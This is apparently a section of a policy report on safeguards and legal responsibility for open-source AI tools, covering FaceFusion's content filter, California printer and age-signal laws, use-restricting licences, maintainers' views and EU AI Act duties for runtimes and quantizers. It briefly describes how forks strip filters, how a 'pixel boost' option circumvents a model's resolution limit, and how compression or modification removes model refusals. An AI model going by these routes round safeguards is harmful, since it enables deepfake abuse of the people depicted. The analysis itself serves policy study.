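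There is very little evidence about the real proportions. According to *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), GitHub, the site that hosts most open-source projects, appears to have limited an early face-swapping project to logged-in users in 2018 and dropped the restriction in 2019. Download counts from before, during and after the restriction would give a rough idea of how many people a small obstacle puts off, though not of how many found another program. Without those counts, the episode shows only that GitHub was willing to try the restriction.

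The nearest thing to a measurement of what such a safeguard achieves is still the rise in legal sales after search engines stopped linking to pirated material. But the people searching could buy a legal copy instead, an option that someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate doesn't have. Sokhansanj concedes that misuse of local models is hard to trace and that most conclusions about it are based on research into hosted models.

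### FaceFusion's content filter

FaceFusion is an open-source program that swaps faces in photos and videos on the user's own computer. Its maintainers included a filter that halts the program if it finds sexual content in the material. FaceFusion's *FAQ* gives the reason: "We don't allow NSFW content due to ethical considerations."

A rule against all sexual material suits a face swapper better than a general image generator. A generated picture of a nude adult may depict no real person, but a face swapper puts a real person's face on another body, so a sexual result is much more likely to harm someone. With this rule, the maintainers do not have to judge consent, but they also block swaps that the people shown agreed to. The filter does not stop a fraudster from using a company director's face in a video.

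FaceFusion also gives the people least able to alter the code a reason to get it from the maintainers, with the filter included. The project's README (FaceFusion) warns that installation needs technical skills. *FaceFusion*, Ruhs's notice announcing the program, offers Windows and macOS installers for a one-time payment to people who want to avoid the setup.

People who reused the code treated the filter differently. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, listed 2,514 forks in July 2024, but GitHub counts every copy as a fork, including those people make to contribute a repair. Some developers kept the filter. *FaceFusion Mobile model sets* describes an Android app that produces no file when the filter flags something. The owner of an unofficial online version states in *Legal issue(s)* that they had not changed the code to allow sexual content. However, they were answering a complaint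 that visitors had seen other people's explicit images, and the cause was unclear.

Others removed the filter. On a Hugging Face discussion page, the owner of another copy accepted a user's change that allowed sexual content. If someone hosts such a copy online, people who couldn't have installed the program themselves can use it, which seriously weakens the argument about casual users. The maintainers later strengthened the filter in version 3.2.0, but people who already had an altered copy did not have to update.

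People who want sexual deepfakes can also choose other software. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) found about 7,200 projects by searching GitHub for "deepfake", and reports that most of them generate explicit material. The most popular generator of non-consensual images had 17,200 stars, which are users' bookmarks. FaceFusion had 16,913 in July 2024. These figures don't show how many people gave up when FaceFusion's filter blocked them.

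FaceFusion's FAQ also describes a safeguard that users can't remove by editing code. InsightFace, which supplies a face-swapping model, decided for ethical reasons not to release higher-resolution versions, so nobody else has the weights. But FaceFusion's maintainers, who built a safeguard of their own, weakened InsightFace's by adding an option called pixel boost to work around the low resolution.

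### Banknote detection in image editors

Adobe's image editor Photoshop has included a banknote detector since the early 2000s. A group of central banks developed it, and software and printer makers adopt it voluntarily. GIMP, the best-known open-source image editor, has no equivalent. The central banks keep the detector's workings secret, which would be impossible if GIMP's maintainers published the detector's code with the rest of the program.

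Banknotes are also much easier for software to detect than abusive images. There are relatively few designs, and central banks can add patterns for it to recognise. A counterfeiter also needs suitable paper and a good printer, and has to get the notes past shopkeepers, so the detector is one obstacle among several. A deepfake can start doing harm as soon as someone shares the file.

### Gun-blocking rules for 3D printers

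California has gone further with 3D printers, which people can use to make untraceable guns. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (2026) lists AB 2047 among the laws signed on 26 September. The law is about technology that examines each design file and refuses to print a gun. The enrolled text, which GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) reproduces, introduces the duty in stages:

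1. From July 2027 at the latest, the state's Department of Justice checks every quarter whether ASTM International, a standards organisation, has published standards for the technology.
2. If the standards demonstrate that the technology is feasible, the department has 24 months to publish minimum requirements.
3. One year after that, nobody may sell a 3D printer in California without technology that meets the requirements. Printers that only make props for the entertainment industry are exempt.
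4. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department may stop checking.

If the department found suitable standards in July 2027 and took the full 24 months, the ban would begin in mid-2030, though it may never begin. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, argues that reliable detection is impossible because gun parts often have the same shapes as ordinary parts, such as those of a model hand drill. Udinmwen (2026), in *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, also warns of mistakes with ordinary machine parts and notes that existing printers are exempt.

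Earlier drafts would have affected open-source projects more directly. The first would have made it a misdemeanour for owners to disable the check. The digital rights group EFF argued that this would effectively criminalise open-source firmware, the software that controls the printer. According to CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), a later draft limited the offence to people who intended to make firearms. The final law contains no such offence, though making guns illegally remains a crime.

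Another dropped provision covered how the check would work. 3D Printing Industry's *California bill targeting 3D printed firearms passes Assembly* explains that under one permitted design, a printer would accept instructions only from a single program, perhaps the manufacturer's own. That could have shut out open-source alternatives. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft also mentions designs compatible with open-source software, provided they were at least as effective. That draft did not require the check to stop every attempt at evasion. The law as passed has no general open-source exemption and leaves the technical details to the department.

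A printer is a physical product, so the state can act against the company that sells it. AB 2047 covers selling printers or transferring them for payment, and a rule with the same wording would not reach llama.cpp, which is free to download. AB 2047's most useful idea for AI tools is that someone must show that the technology works before anyone has to install it. Legislators would be wise to attach the same condition to any rule for runtimes, because guard models often block harmless prompts.

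### Age signals from operating systems

California's AB 1043, the Digital Age Assurance Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires operating system providers to ask a device's main user, or that person's parent, for the user's age, and to send apps a signal showing the user's age bracket. Apps can then adjust what they offer.

Many open-source operating systems come from volunteers who keep no accounts for their users. In *The Quiet Clause That May Save Linux From Age-Verification Laws*, Hall (2026) thinks most of these volunteers would be unlikely to collect ages for a state government. On 27 August 2026 California's lawmakers passed AB 1856, which would exempt anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. Debian, Fedora and Ubuntu, three widely used versions of Linux, would qualify, according to a report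 quoted in *Age verification exemptions for open source operating systems feel like Phyrric victories* (Holwerda, 2026). The bill had not reached the governor by 31 August (Novaknown, 2026, *California's 'Linux Exemption' May Be Much Bigger Than Linux*), so the exemption still depended on his approval.

Novaknown also notes that AB 1856 exempts the distributor and not just the open-source product. Microsoft and Google could therefore try to claim the exemption for Windows and Android because they publish open-source software too. Colorado's law, which starts in 2028, has a narrower exemption that also requires the distributor to place no technical or contractual restrictions on installing modified versions. Hall credits the Linux computer maker System76 with helping to secure it.

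If a similar law for AI tools exempted Ollama Inc. as a company, both its local program and its cloud service could be free of the rules. If the law exempted only the program, the cloud service would still be covered.

AB 1043 is a poor model for a misuse filter, because an age signal doesn't inspect anything the user writes or makes. But it exposes a weakness in the removal objection, which depends on the user controlling the computer. A parent who sets up a child's laptop can keep the administrator password, and the child may then be unable to install a different operating system or an unfiltered runtime.

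### Runtimes with optional limits

Sokhansanj's main technical proposal, the "ethical runtime environment", gives that control to whoever sets up the computer. It is an optional layer that users can configure, modify or turn off. A therapist could block answers that might hurt vulnerable patients, parents could set limits for their children, and a laboratory doing sensitive research could keep a log. The layer could also check a model for tampering. If the model crossed one of the user's limits, the layer would stop it until the user expressly allowed it to continue.

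The removal objection has little force against most of these uses. The therapist wants the protection, and so would a housing charity that runs a chatbot for its tenants. Parents want it for their children, though the children may still find another device. The objection holds for someone who owns the computer and wants to write ransomware, because that person will leave the layer off. Sokhansanj accepts this and rejects mandatory restrictions because they would take away the privacy and autonomy that make local AI worth having. The proposal therefore protects people who want safer software but does very little for anyone harmed by a user who leaves the layer off.

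Even willing users may not use the layer if it slows the model down or is hard to set up. Sokhansanj recommends starting with small open-source prototypes that connect to existing tools. Maintainers of llama.cpp or Ollama could help by providing a standard interface for guard models, without choosing the guard or turning it on.

Sokhansanj also proposes safe harbours, which would protect responsible actors from legal liability. These actors might qualify by using tools that record where content came from, or by voluntarily disclosing information about their projects. The objection that users can remove a safeguard applies less to safe harbours than to filters, because a law could reward maintainers for what they publish even if someone else later removes it in a fork. Safe harbours would also give maintainers a reason to build safeguards that few users ask for.

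But a safe harbour helps only maintainers who would otherwise face liability, and a volunteer may face almost none. Some companies might add the cheapest qualifying filter, whether or not it worked. Legislators could discourage this by making protection conditional on publishing the filter's error rates. They would also have to keep an optional scheme from becoming compulsory in practice, since a court might treat its conditions as the normal standard of care and count a failure to meet them against a maintainer.

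### What lawful users could lose

A safeguard's effect on privacy depends on where it runs and what it saves. A guard model that runs on the user's computer and saves nothing reveals nothing to anyone else. A tool that reports blocked prompts to its maintainers would show them what some users had written, including novelists and nurses whose prompts it had wrongly blocked. EFF similarly argued that an amended version of AB 2047 would extend corporate surveillance and censor lawful speech.

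Researchers also need to be able to turn a filter off. To test whether a quantized model still refuses dangerous requests, they have to see the model's own output. A filter that blocked harmful answers first would make a damaged model look safe. AB 2047 addresses a related problem by protecting people from civil liability if they share gun designs solely to develop or test the blocking technology. An exemption for AI researchers would be harder to build into a runtime, because the software can't distinguish researchers from other users without proof of identity.

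Governments could also use the same machinery for censorship. Once a runtime can compare every prompt with a list of forbidden subjects, adding a banned book or a protest slogan takes little work. Sokhansanj notes that China already requires AI services to screen out prohibited content and promote "socialist core values". A government could press a runtime's maintainers, or the company that employs them, to do the same. Being free to remove the filter would then help protect activists in that country.

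A filter threatens lawful users more as it becomes harder to remove. A local filter that people can inspect and turn off threatens them very little, even if maintainers turn it on by default. A locked filter, or a law against disabling it, might stop more abusers but would leave everyone else dependent on whoever decides what it blocks. Blocklists of hashes need particular care, because nobody can tell from a hash what it blocks. If maintainers include one to stop models that reproduce the likenesses of known abuse victims, they should name the organisation that compiles it and let an independent body check that it contains nothing else.

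## What do maintainers themselves accept as their responsibility?

Few maintainers have written about harm in general terms, but all of them publish a licence, and the larger projects also have a security policy. Together, these documents show fairly precisely what the maintainers are willing to take responsibility for.

llama.cpp and Ollama use the MIT licence, under which people receive the software "as is". The authors don't promise that it works or suits any purpose, and they accept no liability for claims arising from its use. vLLM and SGLang use the Apache licence, which has a similar disclaimer but allows for laws that override it, for example when the authors were grossly negligent. It also makes users responsible for deciding whether the software is appropriate for them. Anyone who redistributes the software may sell a warranty with it, but only on their own behalf.

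These disclaimers are terms between the maintainers and the people who use the software. A woman whose neighbour uses it to put her face into a pornographic video never agreed to them, so any defence the maintainers have against her claim must come from elsewhere in the law.

### What the security policies cover

The table compares llama.cpp's *Security Policy* from early 2026, vLLM's *Security Policy* and its accompanying guide, and the policy Ollama published with version 0.9.0.

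| Project | What the maintainers take on | What they leave to whoever runs the software |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Flaws in the core code, the GGUF library and most of the server | Isolating untrusted models, keeping the server off untrusted networks, separating different users' data |
| vLLM | Reported flaws, ranked by severity, with private repairs for the worst | Firewalls, a private network between machines, a filter in front of the server |
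| Ollama | A general promise to work on security problems | Installing updates, securing access to hosted copies, watching for unusual activity |

llama.cpp's maintainers draw the narrowest boundary. In January 2026 they merged a change whose title was "narrow down the scope of what we consider a vulnerability". Attacks that merely crash the server now count as ordinary bugs, and so do flaws in experimental features. The maintainers also tell anyone who must expose llama.cpp to an untrusted network not to use its server at all, although reaching a model from other machines is a common reason to want a server.

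The policy is unclear about malicious model files, which caused most of the llama.cpp vulnerabilities Sen and colleagues collected. It lists the code that reads those files as covered. But the maintainers also advise users to run untrusted models in isolation, and they don't count problems that fall under that advice as vulnerabilities.

vLLM's maintainers describe their software's weaknesses in much more detail. According to vLLM's security guide, an operator can set a key that people must supply to use the server, but the key protects only some of its addresses. One unprotected address, `/invocations`, lets anyone who can reach the server run the model without the key. The maintainers recommend a reverse proxy, a separate program that passes on only approved requests. That helps operators who read a long technical guide. Someone who sets a key and assumes that the server is now locked would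 be safer if the key covered everything.

vLLM's maintainers may privately warn some organisations about severe flaws, typically a few days before releasing the fix. An organisation can qualify by running vLLM on a large scale, having an established security team or contributing regularly to the project. A housing charity with one server would probably have to wait for the public notice.

All three policies protect the people who run the software but don't cover harm that those people do to others, such as fraud or fake nudes.

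### Why open-source licences don't restrict use

Maintainers who wanted their licence to forbid harmful uses could no longer call it open source. The Open Source Definition, the usual standard, rules out any licence that restricts who may use a program or in what field. The free software movement similarly holds that anyone should be free to run a program for any purpose, which it calls "freedom 0". Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* (2022) traces that movement to a grievance of its founder, Richard Stallman, who could not repair a printer because he was unable to edit its software.

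There are also practical reasons for the rule. Programs combine code from many authors, and if each author banned something different, anyone using the combined program would have to obey every ban. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020), which proposes restricting use, concedes that company lawyers would have to examine each restriction. It also cites research suggesting that permissive licences attract more contributors and can draw people away from competing projects with stricter terms.

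Adding restrictions later is also difficult. llama.cpp's maintainers could restrict future versions, but everyone could keep using the old ones under the MIT licence. ComfyUI's GPL requires people to pass on the freedoms they received, so its maintainers would first need the agreement of everyone whose code they wanted to keep.

### Have restrictive licences been enforced?

Some developers use licenses to restrict how their work is used. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let people use and share a model but forbid specific uses, such as creating malware or deceiving people. The programmer Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote the Hippocratic License, which forbids uses that violate human rights.

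*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Of the nearly 650,000 that had a licence, 12.1% used one with behavioural-use restrictions and 61.5% used an ordinary open-source licence. The paper describes adoption of these restrictions as growing, which may be true of the number of models. But it cites an earlier study that put the share at over 20%, so the share has fallen unless the two studies counted differently.

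The restrictions mostly apply to models, and a user's choice of runtime doesn't remove them. Someone who runs Meta's Llama in llama.cpp still has to follow Meta's rules, even though llama.cpp's own licence has no such rules. Some people want to restrict code too. McDuff and colleagues offered an online tool for writing restrictive licences, and nearly half of the 308 licences people created with it covered source code. Those people were already looking for a restrictive licence, so they don't represent developers in general.

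No reported court case appears to have enforced the use restrictions in RAIL or the Hippocratic License. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking compliance with such terms "severely lacking". Existing scanners can detect copied code but not how it is used. A developer also has to find the offender before enforcing a restriction, and someone making deepfakes at home is very hard to find. A restriction might be more useful against a company that openly sells a nudify app, because the company is easy to identify and has money to lose.

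*On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should be able to add restrictions after release or withdraw a licence. One example is WizardLM 2, a model that Microsoft published under an Apache licence and quickly deleted because nobody had tested it for toxic output. By then people had copied and reshared the model, and Microsoft could not revoke their licence to use it.

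Under their proposal, a developer who learned that people were using a workplace safety model for mass surveillance could ban that use for everyone and give users 30 days to comply. The developer would have to act in good faith and could not single out a competitor. Companies that check their licences would probably obey, but the proposal does little about deliberate misuse of a local tool, because someone writing ransomware would ignore the ban.

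### Inside a deepfake project

The most detailed evidence of what maintainers believe comes from Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source*. They interviewed eleven people from an open-source project for swapping faces in videos, including developers, moderators, hobbyists and professional users. All identified as men, and they had spent a median of two years with the project. The project's leaders had published a statement against unethical uses, and their chat server banned anyone who discussed sexual deepfakes.

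The leaders thought they had very little control over what people did with the software. They had considered a watermark and a pornography filter, but decided against both because anyone could remove them. One leader feared that a filter would drive people to a fork whose community had no ethical rules. Others objected on principle that forced restrictions would invade users' computers.

The leaders did control whom they helped. They refused to advise people who wanted to make pornography and expelled some who asked. One leader didn't object to pornography itself, but he supported a ban on all such requests because he didn't want to investigate who had consented. Refusing help takes volunteers little effort and requires no change to the code. But as one leader recognised, people making forbidden videos won't say so when they ask for help.

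The participants gave several reasons for carrying on:

- The technique was already public, so other people would build the same thing. One leader said this even when discussing the likelihood that someone had used the project to try to influence an election.
- Users are to blame for what they make, just as nobody blames a paint manufacturer for an offensive painting.
- Ordinary people should have access to tools that otherwise only film studios and researchers could use.
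- If deepfakes become common, people will learn not to trust every video.

The last argument is weak for sexual deepfakes, which can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows they are fake. Some participants also took comfort in how hard it was to make a convincing fake, but the leaders were working to make the results more realistic.

One participant disagreed that restrictions were pointless. He or she thought that building them into the software would stop many people, because those who want abusive images mostly "just want the end result" and don't care how the program works. The researchers also question how helpless the leaders really were, since one who complained that the licence left him no control had helped to choose it.

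Outside pressure and concern for the project's reputation changed what the leaders did, although appeals to the licence had not. Google had removed the project from its search results, and GitHub had put it behind a login page. A leader adopted a code of conduct to get the login page removed, and he worked with GitHub to delete pornographic images from old discussions.

Eleven people from one project don't represent open-source developers in general. The researchers chose this project because its leaders were unusually willing to discuss ethics, so other deepfake developers may care less about it. Maintainers of a general runtime are also in a different position, since face-swapping is only a small part of what people use it for.

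### What newer research adds

There seems to be no comparable study of the people who maintain llama.cpp, vLLM or Ollama. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (2025) still cites Widder and colleagues on how contributors think about ethics. Widder and Nafus later interviewed engineers who build different parts of AI systems. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), these engineers took responsibility only for the parts they directly controlled, which could lead them to ignore harm elsewhere. llama.cpp's security policy limits responsibility in much the same way.

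*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where people from several sectors disagreed about whether openness should be mandatory or conditional, and whether it was enough without further rules. Most participants were not maintainers, so the workshop shows that the rule against restricting use is in dispute, but not how many maintainers would give it up.

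### Maintainers who acted

Roop was a popular program that could put a person's face into a video using a single photograph. Its developers said they had taken measures against nudity but weren't liable for what users did. Its author stopped development after finding that another developer had added a "problematic video" to the documentation during the author's break in mid-2023. In a closing note, which survives in a copy of Roop, the author called this a breach of trust and said they no longer wished to oversee software "with such ethical issues".

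The note also said that people could still use the program. The author was free to stop contributing, but the software remained available, and another developer was still releasing new versions of a fork, roop unleashed, in October 2023. The same author's plug-in for an image generator, sd-webui-roop, came with a warning that the project might shut down or add watermarks "if requested by law". The author thereby accepted a duty to obey the authorities, but not to act before they ask.

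FaceFusion's maintainers built a filter. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* reports that FaceSwap's maintainers announced "zero tolerance" for sexual content but added no real technical barrier to it.

Hugging Face intervened in 2022 over GPT-4chan, a model that the researcher Yannic Kilcher had trained on more than 130 million posts from a forum notorious for hate speech. Kilcher had used it to post over 30,000 messages there. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* recounts that Hugging Face's chief executive first suggested keeping the model online with more warnings and fewer easy ways to run it. The staff eventually blocked it, although one user protested that "a model is a tool". Hugging Face could block the model because it was hosting it. It cannot disable a copy of llama.cpp on someone's laptop, even though it now employs the core team.

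### Volunteers' limits and authors' choices

A volunteer who publishes a runtime gives strangers something useful and may get nothing back. If publishing it brought an open-ended duty to prevent harm, conscientious people might be the first to quit, leaving users with software that nobody repairs. Volunteers already struggle with the work they have. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) cites a report that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, considers its security mailing list almost unmanageable because of AI-generated bug reports. llama.cpp's maintainers refuse reports that an AI wrote on its own.

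It would also be unfair to blame maintainers for failing to act on requests they never see. But their ignorance can be partly a choice. One of the leaders Widder and colleagues interviewed sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports, and he tried not to read those details because the reports helped him improve the software. A maintainer who receives no such reports has a better excuse, and most users would prefer that maintainers not receive them.

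The case for wider duties rests on the default settings, installation commands and documentation warnings, which maintainers write themselves and can write without knowing any user. They can foresee that many people will copy a command without understanding it. Ollama's decision to leave access control to users therefore doesn't settle who is responsible for an exposed Docker installation.

Maintainers also write their own advertising and choose which models to list in their catalogues. The deepfake project's leaders complained that a rival's GitHub page sent users to a pornographic website for technical support. The rival's developers could hardly claim to be neutral about how people used their program. A company that lists a model as "uncensored" has chosen both the model and the selling point. It doesn't know what any particular customer will do, but it can read the model's description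 and test the model before listing it.

The volunteers' argument is strongest against having to monitor or police users, and much weaker against having to correct a misleading instruction, because a correction takes little time and maintainers don't need to know who will read it.

### What company money changes

The objection that maintainers work unpaid largely doesn't apply to Hugging Face and Ollama Inc., which can pay people to test defaults, answer security reports and examine the models they promote. Paid staff still can't see what someone types on a laptop, so funding strengthens the case for careful engineering much more than the case for policing private use.

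Funding also increases maintainers' responsibility as authors. A company has reasons to advertise, simplify installation and offer a catalogue of attractive models, because it profits when more people use its tool. A volunteer can make the same choices, but gains less from them and has fewer resources to check them.

Companies that sell products based on open-source code already accept some responsibility for their own versions. When researchers found a flaw in how vLLM shares stored data between machines, Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) told customers that the affected setup was not the default in its products. The same bulletin calls vLLM a "community-driven project". These descriptions can both be true because Red Hat chooses the settings it ships, while many people write the shared code. A student who contributes a small fix to vLLM doesn't take on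 the responsibilities of Red Hat or Inferact.

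## What does the EU AI Act require of tools in the supply chain?

Maintainers can use a licence to limit what they owe to the people who accept it, but not to escape the EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. The Act has no category for inference runtimes or quantizers. Its duties fall mainly on providers of AI systems and of general-purpose AI models, so what maintainers owe under it depends largely on whether their software counts as either. The Digital Omnibus amended the Act in July 2026, moving several deadlines but keeping the definitions of a system, a model and a provider.

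### Systems, models and components

The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as content or decisions (consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks competently, and others can build it into many different products.

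The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the rule of thumb that a model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. One language model in the guidelines qualifies with only 600 million parameters, so the category includes models small enough to run on a phone.

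The Act's articles mention components without defining them. *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (Osborne, 2025) explains that recital 103, part of the Act's preamble, describes them as the software and data of an AI system, including its models, tools, services and processes. Under recital 97, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital can't override an article's wording.

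### When does a runtime become a system?

By itself, a runtime such as llama.cpp seems to be a component, because it can't generate anything without a weights file. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) support this reading. They exclude free and open-source components meant for integration into an AI system, unless the components themselves amount to an AI system "in part or in whole". The words "in part" are unfortunate because every component is in some sense part of a system, so a literal reading would leave the exclusion with almost nothing to cover.

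A runtime with a chat window is harder to classify, because it has everything a chatbot needs except the model. One example in the transparency guidelines is a company whose customers can use its chatbot or image generator directly, without modifying it or adding components. If users have to find a model themselves, the program doesn't fit that description. But if the program downloads a model when they type one command, they get a working chatbot without assembling anything. The guidelines don't cover this arrangement and aren't binding, so the question may stay open until the EU's Court of Justice decides a case.

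A program that comes with a model is clearly an AI system. Whoever markets it under their own name is its provider, even if another company trained the model.

When the maintainers supply only a component, someone else may become the provider. Suppose a housing charity combines llama.cpp, an open-weight model and a web page into a chatbot for its tenants. The charity has developed a system and put it into service under its own name, which makes it the provider as well as the deployer. It therefore has to make sure tenants know they are talking to an AI, and has to mark the chatbot's answers as AI-generated. A small charity may not expect these duties when it has only connected other people's software.

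### What counts as commercial activity?

A person can publish a system or a model without "placing it on the market" in the Act's sense. The Act defines that phrase in two steps:

1. Placing on the market means making a system or model available in the EU for the first time.
2. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

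Under the AI Act, as under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company can give software away and still be acting commercially. Ollama Inc., whose free program brings customers to its paid cloud service, would struggle to argue that it isn't. A student who writes a runtime for fun has a much better argument. The Commission's Blue Guide, its general handbook on EU product law, treats occasional supplies by hobbyists as normally non-commercial, though a hobbyist who supplies products regularly may be in a weaker position.

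The Act can also cover a system when someone puts it into service, which means supplying it directly to a deployer for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose. This definition doesn't mention commercial activity, so a volunteer who builds a finished chatbot and gives it to a school could be its provider without earning anything. Someone counts as a model's provider only if they have placed it on the market, so the commercial test matters more for people who publish models.

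Under Recital 103, the Act's open-source exemptions do not apply to anyone who charges for a component or makes money from it in other ways, such as by selling technical support or related services, including through a software platform. Certain uses of personal data also count as making money, but putting a component in an open repository does not. The rule does not cover transactions between microenterprises, which have fewer than 10 staff, but Ollama is too large to be a microenterprise.

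Osborne concludes that developers who monetise their components should not expect the exemptions to apply, but the articles that create the main exemptions for systems and tools refer only to the licence. If a company publishes its code under the MIT licence and sells support, it could cite the article to claim an exemption, and a regulator could cite the recital to dispute it. In vLLM's case, the PyTorch Foundation hosts the free code and Inferact intends to sell a commercial engine. It would be odd for the foundation to lose an exemption because of another organisation's sales, but the recital doesn't rule that out.

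### The exemption for open-source systems

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk or fall under the prohibitions in Article 5 or the transparency rules in Article 50.

The last exception removes most of the exemption for the tools discussed here. Article 50 covers systems that interact with people and systems that generate text, images, audio or video, and people use llama.cpp and ComfyUI mostly to build such systems. Osborne says the exemption benefits only systems with minimal or no risk, such as spam filters, which have no obligations anyway. That is nearly right, but an exempt provider also escapes the Article 4 duty to support its staff's understanding of AI.

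The argument that runtime maintainers supply a component therefore protects them better than Article 2(12) does. Publishing a complete chat program under the MIT licence or the GPL does not exempt a company from the transparency rules.

### Suppliers to high-risk systems

Article 25(4) is the part of the Act that deals most directly with toolmakers. It concerns suppliers to high-risk AI systems, which include systems for recruitment, education and law enforcement, and AI that performs a safety function in some regulated products.

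Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants and runs on another firm's closed-source inference engine. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, requires the two companies to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the program's provider needs to comply with the Act. The information might include how the engine logs requests, whether it compresses the model's working memory, and which security flaws its makers know about.

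The Act doesn't specify how much information suppliers have to share. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, sees an advantage in this, because companies can adapt their agreements to the product. But Schnurr also warns that suppliers who find the duty uncertain or excessive may stop supplying high-risk systems, including useful ones in medicine. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

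Article 25(4) exempts anyone who makes tools, services, processes or components, other than general-purpose AI models, available to the public under a free and open-source licence. vLLM's maintainers therefore don't have to sign an agreement with every recruitment company that uses their code. Element Labs couldn't rely on this exemption for LM Studio, which is free to use but closed source, and Meta couldn't rely on it for Llama, which is a general-purpose model.

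The exemption doesn't reduce the recruitment company's obligations. The company still needs to know how vLLM behaves, but it has to learn this from the code and documentation or pay a vendor such as Red Hat for a supported version. *Recital 89* only encourages open-source developers to document their work, for example with model cards and data sheets. Those formats describe models and datasets, so they don't suit a runtime very well. vLLM's security guide would probably help the company more.

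Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reports that the Commission promised guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain. These do not appear to have been published by early December 2026, so toolmakers still lack official advice on what an agreement under Article 25(4) should contain.

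### Does quantizing a model make someone its provider?

Anyone who changes a general-purpose model might become the provider of the new version, with duties of their own. The Act doesn't specify when this happens, but in its 2025 guidelines the European Commission takes the view that it happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (large-scale risks specific to the most advanced models).

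As an indication, the Commission compares the computing used for the change with the computing used to train the original. The person who made the change becomes a provider if

*C*(change) > *C*(original) / 3

If they can't find out or estimate the original figure, they use a third of 10²³ operations instead, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute as 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. In one example, a model has 1.54 billion parameters and was trained on 18 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is about 1.66 × 10²³ operations, which puts the threshold at about 5.5 × 10²². Someone who continued training all of its parameters would reach the threshold after 6 trillion tokens.

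Quantization uses far less compute than the threshold. The table compares three ways of making a 4-bit copy of that model. The estimates assume ten operations to round each weight, sample text of 128 passages with 2,048 tokens each, and the speed that the guidelines use for an A100, an older data-centre GPU.

| What the publisher does | Approximate operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
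| Rounds the weights | 1.5 × 10¹⁰ | 1 in 4 trillion |
| Runs sample text through the model, as AWQ and GPTQ do | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 23 million |
| Repairs the copy with an hour of training on one GPU | 5.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1 in 100,000 |

The second figure is an overestimate because it applies the training formula to a process that mostly runs the model. Even counting the hour of repairs, the publisher would need to run the GPU continuously for nearly 12 years to reach the threshold.

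The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet its criterion, and expects more to meet it as people use more computing to modify models. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how a change affects safety. With far less computing than the threshold, compression can make a model stop refusing many harmful requests, and people can deliberately remove its safeguards.

The Commission could depart from its rule of thumb, because it promises to assess each case individually. Its argument for doing so would be strongest if someone removed the refusals from one of the most advanced open-weight models, since that could change the model's systemic risk. The argument would be weak for a small model that has lost some refusals but gained no abilities.

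Even publishers who crossed the threshold would have to document only their own changes, and an open-source release would usually exempt them from even that. They would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of any training data they had added. They would have to evaluate the model and reduce its risks only if it were a model with systemic risk.

### The duty to mark AI output

Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*, so the duty now applies to them too.

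Providers have this duty even if their users are private individuals. In one example from the transparency guidelines, someone makes deepfakes for a personal Christmas card. The Act exempts personal use, so that person doesn't have to label them, but the program's provider still has to mark the images.

The mark can come from the model, the inference process or a later step. A provider may use a mark that someone else developed, but remains responsible if that mark doesn't meet the requirements. A runtime is therefore a convenient place to add a watermark. For example, a company that builds a product on Transformers could turn on SynthID Text. The European Commission encourages suppliers of open-source components and models to build in marking features where feasible and proportionate, but doesn't require them to.

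Providers must also give people a way to detect the mark, ideally with software that runs on their own devices. This is difficult for open-source programs, because a watermark's secret key can't stay secret on the user's computer. A label in a file's metadata needs no key, but anyone can delete it, and it is lost when someone copies text from a chat window. Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content* reports that the Commission has found no single technique that meets the Act's standards, so providers need to combine several.

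The Act requires only what is technically feasible, and the guidelines let providers take costs into account. However, feasibility doesn't depend on the provider's own resources, so a small company can't argue that a widely available technique is beyond its staff. The guidelines also exclude source code, which is much of what coding agents write, as well as translations and ordinary grammar corrections.

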